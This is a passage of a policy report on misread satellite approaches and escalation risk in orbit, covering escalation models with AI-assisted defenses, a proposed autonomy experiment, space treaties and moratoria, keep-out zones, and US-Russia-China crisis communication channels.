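The diagram has two main feedback loops. In the deterrence loop, AI helps a country respond effectively to a threat, which makes its defenses more credible and discourages further threats. In the escalation loop, other countries don't understand a response and consider it illegitimate. They become more hostile, so the first country sees more threats and builds more counterspace capabilities. Four quantities build up or decline over time: the credibility of deterrence, the perception of threats, counterspace capabilities, and how legitimate other countries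 consider the first country's responses.

Hayden and colleagues worked through four versions of a scenario by hand. In each, Country A's satellite follows one of Country B's national security satellites, and an AI helps Country B respond. The versions differ in how well the AI performs, how easily an enemy can fool it and how well it can explain its decisions.

| Performance | Easy to fool? | Can explain itself? | Deterrence | Escalation |
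|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | No | Falls | Rises |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Falls | Falls |
| High | No | No | Rises | Rises |
| High | No | Yes | Rises | Falls |

In the two versions that escalate, B's satellite moves away from the satellite following it but towards another of A's satellites. A stops following but raises its alert level because it can't tell why B's satellite moved. In the second version in the table, B's satellite makes a similar move, but its AI sends an explanation and the tension eases.

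Before tracing the stories, Hayden and colleagues assumed that deterrence rises whenever the AI is hard to fool and that escalation rises whenever it cannot explain itself. The results follow directly from those assumptions. The model is a useful reminder that a defensive maneuver can look threatening to someone else, but it provides no independent evidence of how often that would happen.

The diagram also doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because human control changes along with the AI's other properties. In the most favorable version, a person chooses B's maneuver, while in the others the AI seems to choose it and carry it out. Hayden and colleagues put a proper comparison of levels of human control outside the scope of their study. They also modeled only B's decisions, so the diagram can't show how two automated defenses would react to each other.

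*Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* (Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing, 2022) presents a model of two competing countries developed by RAND, an American research institute. The paper uses game theory and AI to study how investments in space weapons and defenses might play out. When deterrence failed without leading to total destruction, the attacks followed one of three patterns. In some games, countries attacked satellites at least two years before a ground war. In others, they attacked around the time the war began, mainly to destroy each other's weapons. In the rest, they waited until well after it had started.

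Misperception made the model more stable when a country underestimated an equally strong opponent or mistook a weaker opponent for an equal. In other conditions, it made the model less stable or had no clear effect. The model deals with misjudgments of military strength, so these results may not apply to a misread maneuver. Triezenberg and colleagues also found that the model's complexity made it hard to identify what caused a particular pattern.

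More detail does not necessarily make a model more realistic. In *The Theoretic Foundation for Modelling Arms Race Stability in Outer Space*, Althoff and Konstantinidis (2026) use the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to describe detailed models built on weak theory. Their own model of arms races in space is still a set of diagrams, which they plan to turn into a simulation.

### The missing experiment on autonomy

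No known published study isolates how autonomy affects escalation in space. Eddy and colleagues did not test this in their simulated pursuits, and US Space Command announced no such test as part of the Apollo Maneuvers exercise.

A better experiment would have two teams play the same short crisis many times, with new players each time. Team A would send an inspector satellite towards one of Team B's early-warning satellites. In some runs A would have orders to attack, and in the rest only to take pictures, but the inspector would follow the same path until the last few minutes of its approach. B would get the same sensor data and the same error-prone alarm in every run.

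The organizers would randomly assign B one of four arrangements for responding to an alarm:

| | Response within 20 seconds | Response after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | An officer must choose almost at once | An officer has time to check other sensors |
| Software decides | A preset rule acts at once | A preset rule checks other sensors before acting |

The two rows separate the effect of software from the effect of speed. If both fast arrangements led to more attacks on harmless inspectors, the problem would be haste, and a rule requiring human approval within 20 seconds would not solve it. If software caused more attacks at both speeds, the problem would be the loss of human judgment. The preset rules would need to resemble ones that real operators might use, because a badly written rule could make any automated defense look dangerous.

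The organizers should also vary whether Team A knows that software controls B's defense. A might forgive an automatic response as a mistake, or it might suspect that B was using the software as an excuse. The game would mainly measure how often a harmless inspection led either team to disable a satellite. Play could then continue to see whether the loss of a warning satellite led anyone to raise a nuclear alert, which would test some of the later steps in the escalation chain.

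The experiment would need many more runs than a normal war game. If 20 percent of harmless inspections led to an attack under human control and 50 percent did under software control, the organizers would need about 39 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If software raised the rate only to 30 percent, they would need about 290 of each.

Running that many games with senior officers would be impractical, but a short online version could recruit members of the public. *Out of the Loop Again* reports recruiting 800 British people through a survey website. That would be enough for one comparison of this size if each person played one game against a scripted opponent. Fewer games with experienced satellite operators and human opponents could then test whether training changes the result. The stakes would still be invented, but they would be the same in every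 version, so comparing versions would be more informative than counting the attacks in any one of them.

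## Which laws and norms govern close approaches and anti-satellite weapons?

Without waiting for better experiments, governments could make misread approaches less likely by agreeing on what satellites may do near one another, but so far they have agreed on very little. No treaty limits how close a country may fly a satellite to a rival's early-warning satellite or explicitly requires it to announce the approach. Countries may also put conventional weapons in orbit. The main rules date from 1967, and much of what governments have added since is voluntary.

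### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty binds more than 100 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Article IV bars them from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Sputnik-S, the nuclear-armed satellite that Russia reportedly plans to launch, would break this rule as soon as it reached orbit.

Article IV does not restrict conventional weapons in orbit. It forbids weapons tests and military maneuvers on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in Earth orbit. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports that on December 5 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to conceal it. The US Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States has also tested weapons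 in space. Neither country broke Article IV unless the weapons were nuclear.

Checking whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon would be difficult. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit one another's stations and vehicles on the Moon, but no article gives them a right to inspect satellites. The Secure World Foundation lists better techniques for detecting warheads on satellites as a practical way to strengthen compliance. A warhead's radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspector satellite would have to fly very close to detect it. A strict rule against close approaches would therefore make the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit harder to enforce.

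Article III applies the rest of international law to space, including the United Nations Charter, which bans the threat or use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Destroying another country's satellite in peacetime would almost certainly break that ban. Lawyers disagree about whether ten minutes of jamming would. In wartime, a country may attack objects that make an effective contribution to its enemy's military action, which gives some legal basis to Russia's warning that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become targets. ICEYE-X36 is a harder case because it is registered in the United States, which is not fighting Russia.

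Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, governments are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorize and continually supervise them. The US government therefore answers to China for Starlink's avoidance burns, whether a person or software chose them. Article VII makes the country that launched a satellite liable for damage the satellite causes, but under the 1972 Liability Convention, that country pays for damage in orbit only if it was at fault. Governments have not agreed on what counts as fault in software that steers satellites, so if two automated satellites collided, each government could blame the other's software.

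Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to regulating approaches. It requires countries to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A government must consult the affected countries before it or its nationals go ahead with an activity that it has reason to believe would cause "potentially harmful interference." A government that fears such interference from another country's planned activity may request a consultation.

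The treaty defines neither phrase, sets no deadline and does not explicitly require a government to accept a request for talks. The country planning an approach also decides for itself whether it expects to cause interference, and could honestly conclude that taking photographs does not interfere with anything. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) finds no explicit obligation to notify other countries of a close approach or to keep any distance from their spacecraft.

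A government could still argue that due regard implies a duty to warn. The Philippines reaffirmed the duty of due regard at the UN in July 2026, according to its space agency, PhilSA. But American and Russian satellites have made so many unannounced approaches that it would be hard to show that countries accept a duty to warn.

### Does software defeat the duty to consult?

Ormsbee argues that Article IX assumes people will have time to consult, and that they have none when software moves a satellite in a split second. If the United States had to consult before every Starlink avoidance burn, it would be consulting about every 76 seconds. But Article IX applies only when a government expects potentially harmful interference, and a burn of a few centimeters per second that lowers the risk of a collision would rarely qualify.

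The duty to consult also applies to planned activities. Software may act within seconds, but people spend months or years writing its rules, so governments could consult about those rules before launch. NASA and SpaceX did something similar in 2021 when they agreed that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would stay put. Under the treaty's wording, the duty falls on companies' governments, though Ormsbee describes it as falling on companies too. The US and Chinese governments could therefore agree on which of their companies' satellites should move, without discussing individual burns.

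Ormsbee's argument is more convincing for automatic defenses. A bodyguard satellite that jams intruders could interfere with a foreign satellite seconds after an alarm. The bodyguard's owner would know this when programming it, so Article IX arguably requires the owner to consult beforehand. But no armed force would want to reveal what triggers its jammer, because opponents could exploit that information. This secrecy would prevent useful consultation even if the satellite took an hour to respond.

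Article IX's vague terms and the lack of any penalty for ignoring it explain more of its weakness than automation does. Slow approaches are further evidence that speed is not the main problem. Kosmos 2612 took months to reach ICEYE-X36, and American GSSAP satellites have often approached other satellites without coordination. The Russian and American governments both had plenty of time to consult.

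Ormsbee proposes that automated systems consult one another directly and that operators disclose how much they rely on autonomy. He would enforce this through the licenses that American companies need for launches and radio frequencies. That could work for SpaceX, but it would do little about military satellites, whose approaches cause the most alarm. His proposal for a "reasonable person" standard when software causes harm is more widely useful, because governments could use it to decide who was at fault after a collision.

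### The moratorium on destructive missile tests

In January 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that the test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and that more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. Those pieces make up about 90 percent of the debris still in orbit from all countries' weapons tests. On November 15, 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites. Acton and MacDonald recalled in Defense One that the crew of the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts, had to put on spacesuits and shelter in their escape capsules.

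In April 2022 the United States pledged "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that the United States could still test such missiles against simulated targets. The pledge covers only tests, and only of missiles fired from Earth, so it doesn't rule out destroying a satellite in a war.

The United States gave up little by making the pledge. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it has not said since the Cold War that it intends to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile. It showed in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with a missile defense interceptor, and it still has such interceptors. It also depends heavily on satellites, so it benefits more than most countries from less debris in orbit.

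On December 7, 2022, the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution calling on all countries to commit not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. The General Assembly's official record, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), lists 155 votes in favor, 9 against and 9 abstentions, with 20 countries not voting. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, China, Russia, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted against. India and Pakistan were among those that abstained.

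Many countries that voted for the resolution have not made the pledge. Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) lists the first nine to join the United States: Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France. By October 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union, according to Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*. As of 2025, the total had grown only to 38, including the United States. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has made the pledge.

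No country is known to have carried out a destructive anti-satellite test since 2021. Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian government lawyer, gives the moratorium some of the credit in *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), an account of a UN side event from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna. The evidence for this is weak. Countries destroyed satellites with missiles in 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021. If such events happened at random at that rate, the chance of five years without one would be about one in four.

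Canada wants governments to consider turning the moratorium into a treaty. Schmeichel compares the proposed treaty to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Other countries can observe the tests each treaty covers, so they can verify compliance. Like the 1963 treaty, the new one would be a partial ban, accepted because negotiators could not achieve a complete one. But three of the four countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1963 joined that treaty, while only one of the four that have destroyed satellites with missiles has joined the moratorium.

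The moratorium would not affect close approaches even if every country joined. It omits weapons in orbit, so it would not have covered the fast object that Kosmos 2543 released or the projectile that China reportedly fired from a satellite in October 2026. It also omits jamming, dazzling and cyberattacks. The Secure World Foundation found that countries are using only non-destructive methods in current conflicts, so the moratorium covers none of the attacks on satellites now taking place.

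### Banning weapons or regulating behavior

Russia and China want a treaty that bans placing weapons in space. Their draft, which they proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, would also ban countries from using or threatening force against one another's satellites. O'Meara (2026), in *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?*, reports that after the United States acknowledged in September that it has weapons in orbit, China warned against an arms race and Russia repeated its call for a "legally binding instrument".

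A ban has an advantage over voluntary rules of behavior because it deals with a weapon before anyone can use it. Under voluntary rules, a country could deploy hundreds of armed satellites, follow the rules for years and then attack. The country whose satellites they threatened could not point to a violation until the attack began.

The United States objects that the draft does not adequately define a weapon in space, omits some threats to satellites and has no strong way to check compliance. The draft would not stop countries from building or testing ground-launched missiles, which Russia and China have both used to destroy satellites. It counts a satellite as a weapon if it was made or converted to damage or disrupt other objects, but a robotic arm built for repairs could look exactly like one built for sabotage.

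Each side also doubts the other's sincerity. In 2018 American diplomats called Russian and Chinese efforts for peace in space "hollow and hypocritical" because both countries were developing space weapons. That charge is harder for the United States to make now that it has acknowledged having weapons in orbit. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, arguing that the resolution should have covered all weapons. That argument will be hard to take seriously if Russia launches Sputnik-S.

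For years the United States opposed the Russian-Chinese draft without offering an alternative, which put it on the defensive in UN votes, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. It and its allies then began proposing rules for responsible behavior, such as the test moratorium. Trackers can often see what a satellite does, even when they cannot tell its purpose. But states can apply double standards in judging what is "responsible", as Washington did when it selectively condemned Kosmos 2558.

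The existing rules and the Russian-Chinese draft cover different acts:

| Act | Outer Space Treaty | Test moratorium | Russian-Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit | Banned | Not covered | Banned |
| Putting a conventional weapon in orbit | Allowed | Not covered | Banned |
| Destroying one's own satellite with a missile in a test | Allowed, perhaps after consultation | Ruled out for countries that made the pledge | Allowed |
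| Jamming another country's satellite in peacetime | No specific ban | Not covered | Unclear |
| Approaching another country's satellite without notice | Allowed, with "due regard" | Not covered | Allowed, unless it amounts to a threat of force |

Raju sees no contradiction between the two approaches, although governments have struggled to reconcile them. A ban would work best for weapons that trackers could identify from their numbers and orbits, such as a fleet of hundreds of missile interceptors, while rules of behavior would work better for inspectors and repair craft. But Washington is less likely to give up interceptors than any other weapon, because its Golden Dome missile defense plan includes them. In 2025 only the United States and Israel voted against the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Washington opposed the resolution partly because it mentions the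 draft treaty.

### The UN working group

A UN working group open to all member states is supposed to bring the two camps together. It replaced two planned groups, one on responsible behavior and one on a binding treaty. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028. Its recommendations are due in mid-2028.

Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* recounts that the first session, in April 2025, got stuck on procedure. Russia reportedly kept raising procedural objections after many other countries wanted to move on. In July 2025 the group agreed on an agenda and began to discuss substance, but an article West co-wrote described the progress as cautious and noted silences on key threats.

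In July 2026 delegates finally had proposed wording to discuss. Pakistan submitted draft obligations on a wide range of threats, including uncoordinated close approaches. In a brief, Reitmann (2026), a researcher at the Vienna center, offered text on destructive tests, close approaches and the protection of civilian services. The center also proposed that governments ensure that objects released from their satellites do not endanger other spacecraft. That rule would be useful because releasing fast objects is among the most alarming things Russia's satellites have done. But it covers only safety, so Russia could argue that a projectile fired into empty space had endangered nobody.

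At its next session, the group passed the halfway point of its term without a breakthrough. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense report, says the process had "yielded arguably very little" after two years. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares said the opposing countries seemed to be living in two different worlds. With four sessions left, modest voluntary measures look much more achievable than a treaty.

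### Advance notice and minimum distances

One such measure would be advance notice of close approaches. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggests that governments announce maneuvers and approaches where possible, and refrain from approaches that the other satellite's owner has not agreed to. Governments could send the announcements through the UN under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, in which parties agree to share information about their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable". The UN would then distribute the information, so other governments would not have to search for it on national websites.

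Other countries could check a notice by comparing it with the satellite's track. The same rule would apply to repair craft and inspectors, so nobody would have to decide whether the satellite was a weapon. An attacker could file a false notice as cover, but any departure from the announced path would itself be a warning.

Intelligence agencies would have the strongest incentive to cheat, because an operator who knows that an inspection satellite is coming can switch off transmitters, cover sensors or move the target satellite. Governments could reduce the incentive by requiring notice only for approaches to a few especially sensitive satellites, or only hours ahead. But the phrase "where possible" would let any government withhold notice of its most secret missions, which are the ones most likely to cause alarm.

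Minimum distances would be harder to write into a rule. In low Earth orbit (LEO), unrelated satellites pass near one another all the time, so a limit based on distance alone would produce constant violations. A better rule would also take speed and duration into account. For example, a satellite might need the owner's consent to stay within 50 km of another for more than an hour. Kosmos 2612's long stay beside ICEYE-X36 would have broken this rule, but two satellites passing at 15 km/s would not, because they would be within 50 km of each other for less than 7 seconds.

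Outsiders could also verify a 50 km limit, because public orbital elements are precise enough to detect a long stay well inside that distance. They are too imprecise to check compliance with a 500 m limit.

The rule would need exceptions for satellites that share an orbit for harmless reasons, such as those launched together or neighbors in a large constellation. Adversaries could exploit these exceptions by launching an inspector into a crowded orbital plane. They could also comply with the rule by waiting just outside the limit, and the rule could even make waiting there look acceptable. From 51 km ahead or behind in LEO, a burn of about 3 m/s would bring a satellite to its target in a single orbit.

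### Putting nuclear command satellites off limits

Acton and MacDonald propose much larger keep-out zones in high orbits, where the most important early-warning and nuclear communications satellites are. The United States, Russia and China would agree not to maneuver their spacecraft within 430 miles (about 690 km) of one another's high-altitude satellites. They could make exceptions for occasional repositioning under tight controls, including at least 24 hours' notice.

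The zones would give a satellite's owner more time to react. In geostationary orbit (GEO), a satellite that made a 1 m/s burn at the edge of a zone would take almost three days to drift to the center. A 5 m/s burn would cut that to about half a day, which is usually enough time to ask questions or begin moving away.

But the owner has to notice the intruder entering the zone, and objects in high orbits may be tracked too infrequently to catch this in time. The zones would therefore need better tracking, preferably by telescopes in several countries, so that governments could check a claimed violation for themselves.

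Deciding which satellites should get a zone is also difficult. The zones would stretch 690 km in each direction and include many neighboring satellites. Zones around the six American early-warning satellites and the 11 nuclear communications satellites in service in 2020 would take up about 9 percent of the belt if they didn't overlap. Zones around every American, Russian and Chinese satellite would probably cover most of it. Satellites already inside a zone would need permission to stay and to make their regular small orbit corrections.

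Limiting the zones to satellites with a nuclear role would leave more of orbit open, but governments would have to say which satellites those were. If Beijing listed any of its TJS satellites, which analysts only suspect of providing early warning, it would confirm that role and give its rivals a list of targets. It could also claim zones for ordinary military satellites, and nobody could easily prove that they had no nuclear role. Many such claims would be partly true, because the same satellites often serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

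In peacetime, countries would be tempted to cheat mainly to recover the intelligence they would lose. From 690 km away, a 20 cm telescope could not make out details smaller than about 2 m. GSSAP satellites could still record an object's general shape and movements, but not inspect its antennas. The United States would give up close inspection, which it does well, in exchange for better protection of satellites it badly needs. That seems a good trade, though intelligence agencies might disagree.

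In a conventional war, entanglement could still give an enemy a reason to attack these satellites, and Acton and MacDonald accept that a zone would not stop a country that had decided to attack. They argue that a country with no such intention would have a strong interest in staying out, to avoid being mistaken for an attacker. They also want negotiations to start in peacetime, because agreeing on zones during a war would be nearly impossible.

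The proposal suits GEO best, because satellites in crossing orbits in LEO would constantly pass through one another's zones. The Pentagon is moving much of its missile warning to LEO, but the United States will depend on its high-altitude satellites for years. Zones around a short list of them, and of their Russian and Chinese counterparts, would do more to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding than a weak distance rule for every satellite.

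### What the end of New START removed

New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, legally protected some of each country's satellites from the other until February 5, 2026. Article X barred each country from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification", which include the reconnaissance satellites used to count missiles, submarines and bombers. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow had contained similar rules since 1972.

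When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost their last broad ban on interfering with the satellites and other means each uses to monitor the other's treaty compliance. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests has a similar clause, but it protects only the means of monitoring those tests. In 2022, if Russia had blinded an American reconnaissance satellite that was checking its missile bases, Washington could have accused it of violating New START. Now Washington would have to rely on the UN Charter and the vague duty of due regard.

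Losing New START's protection for satellites matters less in practice because the rule never bound China and set no minimum distance. Russia's Kosmos 2543 came within 20 km of the American intelligence satellite USA 245 in 2020, while the treaty was in force. The treaty protected satellites only in their verification role, so its coverage of early-warning satellites was doubtful. Russia had already weakened the treaty in 2023 by suspending its participation.

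Even so, the old rule had an advantage over keep-out zones because it protected satellites without requiring either country to identify them. Russia could not be sure which American reconnaissance satellites were checking its missiles, so it had a reason to leave all of them alone. A new agreement could extend similar protection to missile-warning satellites and include China. It would ban interference but not approaches, so it would also need notice or distance rules to keep a harmless approach from looking like the start of an attack.

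### Do the autonomous weapons talks cover space?

At a separate UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments gave experts two years to draft international rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as more talks without a firm commitment.

The agreement is not known to include anything specific to space, though the talks are not limited to weapons on Earth. Negotiators have generally defined an autonomous weapon by whether it can select and attack a target without human intervention. A bodyguard satellite that fired a projectile on its own would probably fit that definition. The definition would not cover a satellite that only approached, photographed or dodged another, so new rules would not affect most of the maneuvers that governments might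 misread.

The convention behind the talks also mainly governs conduct during armed conflict, but a satellite's automatic defense could start a confrontation in peacetime. To make their rules useful in orbit, the experts will have to decide whether jamming counts as attacking a target, because countries are more likely to automate a jammer than a gun. The owner of a jammed satellite might respond before finding out whether a person ordered the jamming.

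## How can rivals communicate during an incident in orbit?

The quickest way to find out whether a person ordered a maneuver is to ask the government that owns the satellite. The United States, Russia and China have several ways to reach one another, but they set up nearly all of them for nuclear crises, fighting on Earth or accidental collisions. None is known to have produced a prompt explanation of a suspicious approach to a satellite. The first known U.S. response to Kosmos 2612's approach to ICEYE-X36 was a public accusation.

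| Pair | Channel | Would it cover an unexplained approach? | Last publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia | Leaders' hotline | Yes, like any other subject | Unclear; Moscow said it was idle in November 2024 |
| US–Russia | Nuclear risk reduction centers | No known type of message for it | Probably October 2026, for a missile test |
| US–Russia | Military emergency line | Possibly | 2022, though it was still open in early 2026 |
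| US–China | Leaders' and defense ministries' phone links | Yes, if someone answers | No known use about a satellite |
| US–China | Emails about possible collisions | Only the risk of collision | Routine from the US side; 2025 from China's |
| US–China | AI incident channel | Unclear | Still in development in November 2026 |
| Russia–China | Defense hotline and launch notices | Unclear | No known use about a satellite |

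Diplomatic notes can cover anything, but they are slow. Washington took about eight weeks to answer China's 2021 complaint about Starlink satellites near its space station.

### The United States and Russia

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders could take half a day to arrive. It carries text, which is easier to translate carefully than speech. A 1971 agreement gives the two governments a specific reason to use it. Each must notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date, but China is not a party to it, and parking an inspector satellite beside a warning satellite arguably does not count as interference.

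The nuclear risk reduction centers, which opened in 1988, exchange standard messages around the clock. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) trace them partly to a report by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted each side to inform the other about actions that might be misinterpreted. The centers still do this in wartime. In November 2024, Russia used them to give the United States about 30 minutes' notice before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine. Neither the centers nor the hotline came out of a formal treaty (Union of Concerned Scientists, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*), so the end of New START did not close them.

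The centers would be well suited to handling notices of close approaches. Their staff could pass a notice on without waiting for a presidential phone call, and Russia and the United States would only have to agree on a new form.

The two armed forces also set up an emergency line in 2022 to avoid clashing over Ukraine. That November, an American official said they had used it once. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that they kept the line open while high-level military talks were suspended, and agreed in February 2026 to restart those talks.

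Russia has a poor record of answering questions about satellites. According to RAND's *Space Safety Coordination* (2019), Russia had not responded to any message sent through the American collision-warning system since 2011. In 2015, a Russian satellite moved close to one owned by the company Intelsat and stayed for five months. The responsible Russian agencies did not answer repeated inquiries.

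### The United States and China

In 2014, China asked for the first time that American collision warnings go directly from one military to the other, according to Defense News (2014). Until then, the warnings had gone through diplomats. In November 2015 the two governments announced a direct line for space, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Conflict resolution in space* describes as a way to discuss collisions and any plans that might affect the other country's operations. Engadget's *China and the US create a 'space hotline' to avoid conflicts* (2015) predicted that the two sides would "know the truth right away".

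The line does not seem to have worked that way. In 2023 General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, told Reuters that American officials had talked about opening a line so that "if there is a crisis, we know who we can contact". Payload's *US Considers Space Hotline with China* adds that the officials had not yet consulted China. Saltzman probably would not have needed to propose a line if the 2015 one had been in use. *US and China need a space hotline for orbital emergencies, experts say* reports that a task force sponsored by the Council on Foreign Relations was still calling for a hotline in 2025.

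The United States and China can communicate by email. US Space Command sends its collision warnings to the Beijing Institute of Telecommunications and Tracking Technology (BITTT), a Chinese military research unit that is Beijing's official contact for space safety. For years, the Americans heard almost nothing back. Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit* quotes Lieutenant General John Shaw, then the command's deputy head, as saying, "We never get a response."

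NASA officials would tell their Chinese counterparts that a NASA satellite was about to maneuver and ask them not to maneuver theirs, often without learning whether anyone had read the message. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said that both satellites once moved at the same time and "fortunately we missed" (Werner, 2025, *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*). The Wolf Amendment, a US law, also stops NASA from funding work with China unless Congress and the FBI approve.

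Replies have since become more common. Defense One's *US-China mil-to-mil thaw reaches space* (2024) reports that China contacted Space Command twice in about six months about space safety. In 2025, American agencies agreed to use BITTT as their main contact, because messages from several offices had confused the Chinese side. That August they also told American companies how and when to write to it, according to Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026). A few weeks later, China's space agency contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time. When Drew announced this at a conference, some attendees wondered whether Beijing had changed its policy or just had more to lose now that it was launching large constellations. Concern for its own satellites would probably last longer than a change in policy.

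These emails are a poor way to ask about a suspicious approach. A collision warning gives a time, a distance and a probability, so an inspector satellite that stays safely 10 km away might never trigger one. BITTT is responsible for safety, and its staff may not know about an intelligence mission or may not be allowed to discuss it.

Broader military channels would be better suited to an incident in orbit, but they depend on political relations. China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them at the end of 2023. The Watch reports that in November 2025 the American and Chinese defense chiefs, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". They left the details for later, and there is no public information on whether the channels cover space.

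### Russia and China

Russia and China have had a defense ministry hotline since 2008. Under a 2009 agreement, extended in 2020, they notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. Neither has published a procedure for asking the other about a satellite's maneuvers. They have less need of one than either has with the United States, since neither is known to have protested about the other's satellites.

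### Companies and civil services

Companies can often talk when governments won't. Werner reports that operators of Chinese constellations have contacted SpaceX and OneWeb. But companies first need each other's contact details. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* cites an estimate by Josef Koller, who led space safety for Amazon's constellation, that about 1,500 working satellites pass through the constellation's orbits. Amazon had contact details for only half of them. When his team phoned a Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said they hadn't ordered anything from Amazon. Peng Zhang of the Chinese company GalaxySpace also said his company knew whom to call about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations.

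Civil services could help by keeping a shared directory of contacts. The US Commerce Department is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space to take over from the military the job of sending collision warnings to companies and civil agencies. SpaceNews reports that American and Chinese officials discussed tracking data in 2023 but planned no further meetings. A UN expert group on tracking first met in person in February 2026 and is due to report in 2028. Civil services can tell an operator whom to call about a collision, but a company's duty engineer could not explain why a military satellite was nearby.

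### The AI incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House called them "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). By November 12, the two governments were still developing the channel, which would cover serious incidents involving each country's AI models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

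There is no public evidence that the channel covers satellites. If a Chinese bodyguard satellite jammed an American one by mistake, the incident might qualify only if a learned model, rather than ordinary code, had caused it, although the danger would be identical. The American owner couldn't tell which had caused the jamming and so wouldn't know whether to use the channel.

Who staffs the channel would matter too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American effort to create it. If economic or technology officials run it, they will need a quick way to reach the officers who fly satellites. The simplest fix would be for both governments to agree that the channel covers any unintended act by an automated military system, whatever kind of software runs that system.

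### A call about an approach to a warning satellite

Suppose a Chinese inspector satellite is 520 km along the GEO belt from an American early-warning satellite. The inspector makes a 1 m/s burn and begins to drift towards the American satellite, which it will reach in about two days. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Hours after the burn |
|---|---|
| A telescope detects the drift | 6 |
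| Analysts confirm it and predict the path | 9 |
| Officials in Washington agree on what to say | 15 |
| The message reaches an office in Beijing that can act on it | 17 |
| That office finds the operators and gets permission to answer | 29 |
| Washington has the reply | 30 |
| The inspector arrives, if nothing changes | 48 |

The 12-hour wait in Beijing has a precedent. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador waited about that long to meet a senior Chinese official.

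Secrecy would slow the American side as well. If the caller described a burn of a few centimeters per second within minutes of it happening, China would learn how sensitive American sensors are, so a careful caller would quote only positions that a commercial tracking company could have measured. The caller would not have to say what the American satellite does, though the urgency of the call might give China a clue.

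Governments withhold information even when they want to be noticed. In September 2025, an American military satellite flew close to a British one while China's Shiyan-12 01 passed about 83 km below. Washington and London announced the operation but did not mention the Chinese satellite. The Reuters report *US, China arm for space warfare* (Straits Times, 2026) cites three experts who thought the operation was a signal to Beijing. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the details. If the operation was a signal, Washington and London had no way to know whether China had understood it.

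The most useful questions have answers the caller can check. China could give any reason for the approach, and Washington would have trouble disproving it. But suppose China replied that the inspector would stop 50 km short of the American satellite. At its drift rate of about 3 m/s, the inspector would reach that point roughly 43 hours after the burn. If it kept going, Washington would still have four and a half hours to ask again or start moving its satellite.

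Onboard autonomy could make China's first answer less useful. If software had chosen the burn, the Chinese controllers might learn of it from the American call and need time to read the satellite's logs. Saying that nobody had ordered the burn would sound like an excuse. But the controllers could still override the software by radio, and a visible burn away from the American satellite would support their account.

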